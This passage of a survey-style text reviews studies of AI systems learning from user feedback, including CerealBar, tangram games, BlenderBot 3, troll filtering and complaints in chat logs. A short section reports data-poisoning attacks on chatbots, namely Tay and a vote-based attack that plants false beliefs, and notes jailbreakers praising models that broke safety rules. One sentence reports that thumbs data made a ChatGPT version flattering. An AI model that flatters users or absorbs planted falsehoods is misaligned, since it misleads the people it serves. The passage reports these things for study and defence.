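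Capping *c* at 1 stops the agent from overfitting to approved actions that it is already likely to take. But the weight also slows learning from approved actions that the new agent is unlikely to take, and it has most to learn from those. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in language models that solve mathematics problems. Its method gives successful answers full weight and applies the capped ratio only to failures. Accuracy kept rising even when the model had moved far from the one that produced the data, whereas unweighted training made the model much worse.

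### Eleven rounds of play

The main experiment took 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost about $16,000. After each round, paid judges watched replays of 800 instructions and decided whether the agent had done what the player asked. Suhr and Artzi counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. By this measure, accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points a game. The gains began to level off after the sixth round, but accuracy did not fall back in the next five. Suhr and Artzi suspected that their fairly small network had reached its limits.

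The players' reactions improved too. Between the first and last rounds, the share of actions they approved of rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, and the share they disapproved of fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. The share of players who agreed after the game that the follower had completed every task they gave it rose from 27.7% to 59.8%.

Approval rates would have been a poor substitute for the judges, because people grade a learner against its own recent behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the last of three runs, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People who had previously seen the dog cut through the forbidden squares rated its first step +9.8 on average, while those who had already seen it take the roundabout route rated that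 step −18.3. So a learner that stops improving may lose approval even if it gets no worse.

This also complicates training on old feedback. A CerealBar player in round one may have approved a clumsy move because the agent usually did worse, and that approval still counted as a full +1 when Suhr and Artzi trained the agent for round eleven. They did not test whether old approvals held the later agents back.

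A held-out test supports the judges' finding. The agents followed instructions from earlier games between two people. They received credit for selecting the same cards as the human follower, with less credit the further they stopped from where the follower had stopped. Their score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4 out of 100. The players who gave these instructions had not got used to the agent, so this gain came from training.

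### How much the players had learned

The players gave easier instructions over time. Instructions that named several cards, which were the hardest, fell from 6.5% of the total to 3.7%, while instructions for a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Even an agent that had learned nothing would therefore have seemed to improve.

To separate the two kinds of learning, Suhr and Artzi ran the first agent again alongside the final one after the last round. They assigned players to the two agents at random and did not say which was which. The comparison took 571 games.

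| | Players in the first round | Players after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last agent | not measured | 83.6% |

The first agent did 3.7 points better than it had originally, although its weights were the same. Suhr and Artzi therefore attributed 3.7 points of the 16.9-point rise from 66.7% to 83.6%, or roughly a fifth, to user adaptation. The other 13.2 points are the difference between two agents that faced the same players at the same time, so they are good evidence that the agent itself improved. The 3.7-point estimate is less certain because the judges rated only 400 instructions in this comparison. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

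The empty cell in the table also matters, because the 3.7 points measure only how much the players' new habits helped with the first agent, and players had spent the study adjusting to better ones. If those habits helped more with the last agent, user adaptation contributed more than a fifth of the improvement.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) made the corresponding comparison with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or a version of the newer DALL-E 3. People with the newer model made closer copies. The researchers then ran the descriptions written for the old model through the new one, which produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing differently once they saw what the new model could do. Suhr and Artzi could not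 have run this test with their first-round instructions, because their last agent had trained on them.

Users do not always adapt to a system. Kojima and colleagues reversed the roles in CerealBar so that the system wrote the instructions and people followed them, which left players less room to adapt than when they wrote the instructions. The share of instructions that people carried out as the system had planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3% over 14 rounds. When the researchers brought the first system back at the end, it scored 45.1%, almost the same as before.

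Over time the system's vocabulary shrank, and its instructions more often left out landmarks that a player needed to find a card. Kojima and colleagues suggest that players may have made up for the missing details by exploring. The system would then have counted a vague instruction as a success and learned to write more like it.

### Less feedback, and a weaker start

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi compared five versions of the process over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. All five ran at the same time with the same group of players.

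Passing rewards back to earlier actions made little difference. The version with this step reached 80.3% accuracy in the third round, compared with 78.1% for the version without it, which soon caught up. Negative feedback mattered more. A version that learned only from approvals did about as well as the full method at first, but by the fourth round its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the full method. Its players also disapproved and rebooted more often.

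Another version started from only 2,114 human instructions, about a quarter of the usual number. Its accuracy was 34.8% in the first round, compared with 70.6% for the other versions, and rose to 64.2% by the fifth, still below where the others began. Learning from feedback can thus begin with an agent that fails at most of its tasks, but the early users have a poor experience. Players rated only 2% of this version's first-round games positively.

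The last version used no feedback. After each round, Suhr and Artzi gave it more recorded games between people, equal in number to the games the other versions had played with users. They had enough recordings for three rounds, during which this version did about as well as the ones that learned from feedback. This is surprising because a button press contains far less information than a demonstration of the right move. One likely reason is that feedback concerns the agent's own behaviour, including mistakes that a human follower would never make, so games between people contain no examples of how to avoid them.

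### Reading approval in the next message

Models can also learn without feedback buttons. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) introduces RESPECT, a method that learns from what users write next, a form of implicit feedback. Artzi also worked on this study, which again used a game. A person and a model both see ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes them, and the model selects or deselects figures. They win if the model selects exactly the targets within its ten turns.

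The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which is openly available, has eight billion weights, and takes text and images. Chen and colleagues first trained it on turns from 25 games between people. They trained an adapter rather than the whole model.

After each round, the researchers gave the original IDEFICS2-8B, without further training, the text of the conversations but not the pictures, and asked it whether the player's latest message was positive or negative feedback on the agent's move. The prompt described negative feedback as often containing corrections or words such as "no" and "undo", and positive feedback as including words such as "good" and "yes" or simply moving on to the next figure. One version allowed only these two answers, with an instruction to lean towards negative when in doubt. Another also allowed "neutral".

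This works because recognising satisfaction is much easier than playing the game. Someone who cannot tell which figure "the rabbit facing right" refers to can still tell that "no, that is a bird" is a complaint. When Chen and colleagues had three people judge the same turns, all three agreed in 93% of cases on whether the player was satisfied, but in only 65% on the correct move. When the model judged a message positive, the player was rarely dissatisfied, but about 15% of all its verdicts marked satisfied players as dissatisfied.

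Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of learning from the verdicts, each with both the two-answer and the three-answer prompt. The simplest trained only on moves with positive feedback. The second was a policy gradient like CerealBar's. It used a reward of 1 for positive feedback, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative, and applied a propensity weight only to the negative examples. The negative reward was small partly because bad moves outnumbered good ones by two or three to one. The third was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a published method for training on outputs marked as desirable or undesirable. Before this training, the model won 31.4% of its games.

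| Training method | Answers allowed | Games won, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive moves only | 2 | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Positive moves only | 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Policy gradient | 2 | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Policy gradient | 3 | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO | 2 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| KTO | 3 | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

Each figure is based on about 330 games, so chance alone could shift it by around five points, and small differences in the first four rows mean little. KTO's problems are clearer. With the two-answer prompt, the KTO model began to produce nonsensical commands such as "deselect select", and it still played badly after the researchers blocked these commands in round three. KTO itself may not be the only cause, because the researchers continued training the KTO models from one round to the next but started the others afresh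 each time.

Chen and colleagues ran the best version for three more rounds. It won about 77% of its games in the first two and 81.9% in the last, so nearly all the improvement had come by round three. They also brought back the original model in the last round, and it won 33.0% of its games. The players had begun to use shorter messages and fewer different words, but this barely helped the original model.

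The final model won 82% of its games, but players rescued many of them by correcting its misunderstandings. Its moves exactly matched those of a human judge in about 52% of turns, up from 31%. It needed 6.7 turns per game, while human partners needed 4.6.

### When disapproval is worth learning from

Negative feedback improved the CerealBar agent but seemed to hold back the tangram model. The explanation Chen and colleagues favour is the number of possible moves. The CerealBar agent has five actions, so ruling one out leaves four. The tangram model can select or deselect any combination of ten figures, which makes over a thousand possible moves, so ruling one out gives almost no information about which was right.

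The number of alternatives can't be the full explanation, because a written answer to a mathematics problem has far more of them, and Le Roux and colleagues found that failed answers improved training when weighted properly. The reliability of the signal probably matters too. A failed solution to a mathematics problem is definitely wrong, whereas many of the moves labelled negative in the tangram game had satisfied the player. Discarding negative feedback is safer when it is that unreliable.

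### Paid players and a closed game

Both games were well suited to learning from users, partly because the players had a financial reason to help. CerealBar players earned an average of $21.85 an hour, with a bonus for each point, so they earned more with a better partner. Those who gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions could join an expert group with bonuses 50% higher. Tangram players did not have to give feedback, but they too earned a bonus for winning. Their estimated hourly pay rose from about $13 to $23 as the model improved. Players in both games had also passed a quiz on the rules.

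Pay also kept people playing with a weak agent. Most customers who met an agent as weak as the one with 2% positive ratings would leave, and the feedback would stop when it was most useful. Kojima and colleagues saw a milder form of this even with paid players, who in trial runs grew frustrated with a poor first system and gave it little to learn from.

Approval was also a fairly reliable measure of success in these games, because a leader in CerealBar can see whether the follower stepped on the right card, and the follower can't score points by flattering the leader.

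Finally, the game's rules never changed, and Suhr and Artzi state that they did not study how an agent learns new tasks. Their result shows that users' reactions can improve an agent at a fixed task, but not whether the same loop could keep up with concept drift. Chen and colleagues expect that their model lost some general abilities while it specialised in tangrams, but they did not measure the loss.

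Some evidence suggests that the approach also works on less artificial tasks. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a similar loop in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* to train a system that answers questions by picking out a passage of text. It improved over thousands of exchanges with people looking for information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) extends learning from follow-up messages to open-ended chat. Chen and colleagues warn that users could also reward a model for harmful answers by sending friendly replies, though the players in their game had no reason to try.

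## A public chatbot and its hostile users: BlenderBot 3

Unlike the paid players in both games, members of the public have no financial reason to help a free chatbot, and some would rather make it say something offensive. Meta met both cooperative and hostile users when it opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The chatbot was built on a language model with 175 billion weights, and it could search the internet and keep notes from earlier conversations. Meta presented it as a research prototype and told users, in a banner on the site, that it had faults and that their feedback could help to improve it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published the conversations that users had agreed to share and introduced a retrained model, BlenderBot 3x.

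### What the buttons collected

Every reply came with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. After a thumbs-down, the site asked what was wrong and offered a list of reasons, such as off topic, nonsensical or inappropriate. Users could then describe the problem in their own words, and the chatbot tried to recover and carry on. Xu and colleagues trained on the ratings and the chosen reasons, but not on the written comments.

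In all, Xu and colleagues collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analysed in detail the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. During that time, 31% of users gave feedback, but users rated only about 4% of the chatbot's replies, with roughly as many thumbs down as up.

One reason for the low rate is that rating a reply interrupts the conversation. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the chatbot. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," and would judge it only afterwards. Behrooz and colleagues concluded that the more absorbing a conversation is, the less likely people are to stop and rate replies. If so, the ratings undercount the replies people enjoyed most. Their questionnaire does not confirm this. The half of participants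 who saw a version with a simple drawn face found the chatbot more engaging than the others did. They also said they were slightly more willing to give feedback, although the difference in willingness could be due to chance.

About 30% of participants had conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial or toxic. They classed a conversation this way if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. Paid raters judged only 45% of the users' messages in these conversations to be good, compared with 77% of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot also gave inappropriate replies more often in adversarial conversations (2.4% of replies) than in ordinary ones (0.6%).

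The number of hostile users depends partly on publicity. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with people who came through advertisements, and far fewer of them were hostile. News stories and social media posts followed the launch, and many users then wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

### How often the clicks were right

Xu and colleagues checked the feedback by asking paid raters to judge samples of replies that users had rated, along with some that nobody had rated. Three people judged each reply, and the majority decided. The last column of this table extrapolates from those verdicts to all the replies in each row, to estimate how many wrong labels the model would learn from if its developers trusted every click.

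| Users' reaction | Replies | Judged good by raters | Wrong lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | none |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 5,300 |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 14,200 |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 8,300 |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% | 3,700 |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 1,000 |

Acting on the 26,747 "nonsensical" flags alone would have penalized about 14,200 acceptable replies. Across all four reasons, 49% of thumbs-down clicks were on replies that the raters considered good.

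A thumbs-down was still informative, since 51% of the replies that received one were bad, compared with 17.5% of those that users didn't rate. Even among replies with a thumbs-up, 10.3% were bad. Unreported faults were the larger problem. Judging by the raters' verdicts, about 460,000 of the unrated replies were bad, so users flagged only about one bad reply in 17, close to the one in 20 assumed for the ticket office.

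The raters could also be wrong. They could tell from a transcript whether a reply made sense, but not whether it gave the user what they wanted, so some of the 14,200 replies probably did disappoint users. Xu and colleagues took the high rate of disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to judge conversation.

Hostile users did not necessarily misuse the feedback buttons, and their flags were if anything slightly more accurate than other users'. In adversarial conversations, raters judged 48.2% of the replies flagged as nonsensical to be good, compared with 54.4% in ordinary conversations. This is partly because the chatbot gave hostile users more bad replies to flag. Hostile users' likes were less reliable, since raters accepted 80.9% of the replies these users liked, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

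### From clicks to a reward model

Because single clicks were unreliable, Xu and colleagues first used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. A reward model can even out mistakes in individual clicks and label the 96% of replies that no user rated.

A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users agreed with paid raters on 80.7% of test messages. Removing untrustworthy users raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 paid labels reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources raised this only to 89.2%. The test favoured the paid labels because the same kind of rater supplied the correct answers. It also included only messages on which all three raters agreed, which left out the hardest cases.

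The method for removing untrustworthy users came from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, another Meta study. It has four steps:

1. Divide the users' labels into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels in this one.
3. Count how often each user's labels differ from the predictions.
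4. Discard everything from users who differ too often.

The method needs most labels to be honest, because the model that checks the users has itself learned from them.

Ju and colleagues compared this filter with others on a small task in which a model learned from 200 labelled messages to tell safe language from unsafe. They simulated both honest helpers and trolls who mislabel messages on purpose. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them safe. The table shows the trained model's error rate.

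| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls' wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Discarding whole users also discards the correct labels that a part-time troll provides. The best filter therefore removed the worst users entirely and only the suspicious labels of everyone else. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters made results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, so it could not recognise the false ones. The filters also made results slightly worse when everyone was honest, because they discarded some good labels. In a real service, those labels would tend to come from people whose honest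 opinions differ from the majority's.

### Training the chatbot to avoid bad replies

Once the reward model had sorted replies into good and bad, the good ones could serve as ordinary training examples. For the bad ones, Xu and colleagues used a method from *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022). A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and usually picks one of the highest. For each token in a bad reply, the Cringe loss takes an alternative from among the model's own highest-scoring tokens and computes

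L = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt)),

where s_bad is the score of the token in the bad reply and s_alt is the score of the alternative. Training reduces L by lowering the first score relative to the second. If the bad token leads by 2 points, L is about 2.13. It drops to 0.69 when the two are level and to 0.13 when the bad token trails by 2. From there L has little further to fall, so training mostly leaves the token alone. This keeps bad examples from dominating training, a danger that the CerealBar researchers dealt with by weighting disapproved actions. The complete loss adds L, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual loss for good replies.

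The alternative is only the model's own guess and may be no better than the token it replaces, so the method gives the model clearer guidance on what to avoid than on what to write instead.

Trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, with three billion weights, show how much the reward model contributed. Before retraining, the reward model rated 83.3% of its replies as good. Training directly on users' clicks raised the figure to 85.1%. Training with a reward model that had learned only from those clicks raised it to 89.5%, and using the fuller reward model, which had also learned from paid labels and existing safety data, raised it to 90.4%. These scores overstate the quality of any version trained to score well on the reward model. But a second measure, word overlap with reference replies written by members of the lab, was also highest with the fuller reward model, and it fell when the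 chatbot was trained directly on clicks. Training the chatbot to imitate users' own messages lowered the share of replies rated good to 79.0%, which is unsurprising given the poor quality of many of those messages.

### What improved, and for how long

Paid raters judged the full-sized model's replies in 213 conversations that had not been used to train the reward model. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good. That share rose to 88.7% after one pass of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. The version from the third pass became BlenderBot 3x.

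Meta also put the new model on the public site. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. This comparison covered only 957 conversations, so the small difference in thumbs-down clicks means little. Raters found fewer nonsensical and fewer repetitive replies from the new model, but users flagged slightly more of both.

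The raters behind the 94.4% figure were of the same kind as those whose labels had trained the reward model, so part of the gain may come from fitting their particular tastes. The set of 213 conversations also excluded unsafe ones.

In the most hostile conversations, the smaller chatbot gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before it learned from the reward model and 59.8% afterwards, so safety needed separate work. Penalising unsafe replies raised this only to 64.8% and often made the chatbot incoherent, because it still had no example of what to say. Xu and colleagues then took dangerous messages from hostile users and trained the chatbot to answer them with a response the developers supplied, which was to call the topic sensitive and offer to change the subject. At first it did this in harmless conversations too, so they used the Cringe loss to penalise the same answer there. After this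 training, 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, with no loss in the reward model's score.

All three passes of training drew on the same batch of user conversations. Between passes, the chatbot wrote new replies and the reward model labelled them, with no new users involved. Meta had therefore completed only one round of deployment and retraining. One round cannot show whether the gains would continue or errors would build up over many rounds, which Ju and colleagues named as an open question.

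The nearest evidence comes from a related Meta project with paid participants. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked people to complete tasks with chatbots, such as finding a recipe, and to give feedback on every reply. The researchers retrained the chatbots, deployed them again and collected more feedback, and a second retraining improved the results further. However, the study covered only two rounds, and the participants had no reason to sabotage the chatbots.

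### Attacks on what a chatbot learns

The best-known public attack on a chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, six years before BlenderBot 3. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day Tay was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability. That explanation doesn't establish how much of the damage came from Tay learning from users and how much from users provoking it into offensive replies.

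Tay's failure was obvious to anyone who read its posts, but an attack on a model's training data can be much harder to notice. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that one user, able only to write prompts and vote on replies, can plant false information in a shared model that later trains on those votes. The false information can then appear in answers to other people. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one account contributes to training and by testing each new version for false claims that the old one did not make.

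Meta later tried a different safeguard. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "love" reactions that users attached to only about 0.1% of replies from the company's Meta AI assistant. The developers filtered this data very little and kept even adversarial examples. They relied instead on two more reward models, one trained on experts' preferences for helpful answers and one that penalised harmful ones, so that users' approval was never the only goal. Sincere approval can also distort training, as OpenAI found when thumbs data contributed to a flattering version of ChatGPT.

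### What giving feedback does to users

Asking people to correct a system may change their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with deliberate errors in 18 photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes, believing that the system would learn from them. Others only marked each image as right or wrong. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its errors became rarer over time. The researchers thought this was because fixing a mistake takes effort, which makes the mistake easier to remember.

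Only one of the two groups made corrections, and only that group expected the system to learn. A follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), tested these two factors separately with 107 people, some of them from the original experiment. Expecting the system to learn made no difference. People who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were no longer significantly lower. The original effect may therefore be weaker than it seemed.

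The follow-up also included a more subjective task, choosing which words best indicate the subject of a textbook passage. Giving feedback on this task did not lower trust, and participants thought the system was improving although its accuracy never changed. Rating a chatbot's replies is probably closer to this task than to finding faces. Chatbot users can also ignore the feedback buttons, while participants in the photograph experiments had to respond to every image.

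Some designers expect feedback to increase trust. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to build a feedback tool and watched 13 eBay users try it. Participants said that a tool made specifically for AI features made them more confident that the company would act on their reports. This evidence is limited, and it concerns trust in the company, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust in the system's output. A user could easily come to trust the company more and the output less, or the reverse.

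The eBay study explains more about why feedback goes wrong. Frik and colleagues examined 40 popular products with generative AI and found that 32 asked for feedback, but most did not explain what would happen to it. Participants readily used thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. When they imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A model that learns only from thumbs may therefore receive little feedback on its worst failures. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option.

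Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the latest output or the whole feature. If these ratings are used for training, a click meant for the whole feature becomes a wrong label on one output. Frik and colleagues advise placing the buttons directly below the output and stating what the buttons rate. They also suggest a short list of reasons in plain words, an optional comment box, and a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback.

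More detailed questions can produce better training data. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, chatbots improved more when people identified the part that had failed, such as a poor search query, than when they only judged the final reply. But those people were paid, and Frik and colleagues found that long forms can discourage ordinary users.

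## Ordinary conversations as training data for language models

BlenderBot 3's users rated only about 4% of its replies, but everyone who kept chatting reacted in what they typed next. Two large public collections of chats let researchers look for this implicit feedback. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) contains a million conversations with 25 models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) consider WildChat closer to everyday use because many LMSYS users came to test and compare models.

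### What counts as feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one turn and removed those that were offensive or not in English. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted a summary" | 37 |
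| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said Tuesday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

Praise is rare, they suggest, because a correction may get the user a better answer and a thank-you won't.

They then used a language model to search for feedback. In the conversations they had already read, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched their own findings, and it missed 43 of the 101 cases they had found. Some of its errors were debatable. One user, told that the model was a machine-learning system, asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The search model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader had labeled it a new question. The search found 173,859 pieces of feedback in the whole collection. If the error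 rate was the same throughout, a human reader would accept about 75,000 of them.

Estimates of how common feedback is differ widely. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, gave GPT-4 a list of 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found at least one in 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample was small, but the gap is probably due mainly to what they counted as feedback. They included "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because it implies that the first plot fell short, though it could equally be the next step in a job that is going well. Even with shared guidelines, two of the researchers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.70 on whether a message was feedback at all, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

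Praise is also an unreliable sign of a good answer. In the LMSYS data, Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were on average vaguer and slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Some people are also polite about answers that didn't help them, a problem that *Learning through Discernment* (2026) discusses in its work on learning from users' reactions.

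### Where training on complaints helped, and where it did not

Because of these problems with praise, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. A complaint often describes what was wrong with an answer, so a model that reads it should be able to write a better answer, which other models could then learn from.

To test this, the researchers collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new answers. In one version, the prompt included the original request, the old answer and the complaint. In another, it included only the request. A control version used randomly chosen requests, also without feedback. Each version had 20,000 examples. The researchers trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, then used GPT-4 to score the trained models on two benchmarks. The test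 questions were the 80 short ones in MT-Bench, which people wrote for testing, and 500 of the longer, harder requests in WildBench, which come from real users.

The table gives the scores after training on WildChat. Higher is better, and the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
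| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Vicuna's and Mistral's scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its score before training. With LMSYS data, the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since random requests produced them too.

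An example from later work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests why training on complaints can harm a model. A user asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. GPT-4o-mini writes a vegan recipe, and the training data pairs it with the original request, which never mentioned vegan food. A model trained on many such pairs learns to guess at unstated preferences. Guessing may help with short, vague questions, but most WildBench requests state in detail what the user wants, and guessing leads the model away from that. Liu and colleagues offer much the same explanation, though they did not test it.

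### Was the judge at fault?

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two answers to each request directly. When the reward model was not given the complaint, it preferred the answer that took the complaint into account in only 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was given the complaint, it preferred that answer in 48% and 44% of cases, still less than half.

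There was already some reason to doubt this reward model. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had trained models on praised answers and compared them with the untrained versions. A person preferred the trained version in 69% of comparisons for the smallest model and 81.5% for the next. The reward model that Liu and colleagues later used put these figures at 48% and 60%. (The untrained versions had never learned to chat, so they were easy to beat.)

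In their reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that flawed evaluation explains the earlier negative findings. They began with errors they had planted, so they knew what a correct revision had to fix. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and software, and had another model damage each answer in four ways. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, a command for deleting inactive accounts lost the condition that limited it to inactive ones, so it would have deleted every account.

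The same model also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix each error. The researchers then had a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) revise the damaged answers with and without the complaint. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real chats. The table gives the share of revisions that a third model judged to have dealt with the problem.

| Revising model | Source of complaints | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
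|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller | Planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Larger | Real chats | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller | Real chats | 26% | 53% |

Simply saying that an answer was wrong also raised the success rate on planted errors, by 3 to 10 percentage points.

Finally, they had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. They looked at cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, so the right choice was clear. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose correctly in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases from real chats. It did better on the smaller model's revisions (80.8% and 54%), probably because the errors that the smaller model failed to fix without the complaint were easier to spot. The judge also tended to favour revisions that improved the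 style. When a model cannot find an error without help, a similar model is therefore likely to miss it when judging, and users' complaints are most valuable for these errors.

The evidence from planted errors is convincing, but the evidence from real chats is weaker. In the test on real chats, a revision passed if a model judged that it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint. That model's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Before the test, the researchers removed the 52% of real complaints that a model considered matters of personal taste or otherwise irrelevant to other users, including ones like the request for vegan pasta.

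The reply also involved no model training. It undermines Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons, but less clearly their WildBench results. Those scores came from answers to new requests, so there was no hidden complaint for the judge to overlook, although a preference for polished style could still have distorted them. The two findings are compatible, because a complaint can help repair the answer it refers to without being good training data for other people's requests.

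Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tried to measure how much of users' feedback applies more widely. They had a model split each message into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original request. For example, if a user asked for a short explanation, "this is too long" is a correction that any good answer must respect, "use a kitchen analogy" is an optional refinement, and "now write me a poem" is not feedback on the explanation. In a collection drawn from real chats, only 19% of the points were corrections, while 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave no usable direction for improving the answer.

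They also found that real users gave usable feedback much less often than simulated users. A model judged the feedback fully usable (relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do) in 50.4% of tasks with real feedback and 97.0% of tasks with simulated feedback. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how well a method would work in deployment.

### Training a model on its own hindsight

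*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes a method that doesn't need to sort messages into praise and complaints. RESPECT, the method from the tangram game, asked a model for a verdict on each reaction. The newer method measures how the reaction would have changed the model's answer. It is a form of self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to imitate another, while here a model learns to imitate itself with the benefit of hindsight. It works as follows:

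1. The model receives a request and writes an answer, token by token.
2. The user sends a follow-up message.
3. The system gives the model the original request again, together with the follow-up, which it labels as a future message to use as guidance.
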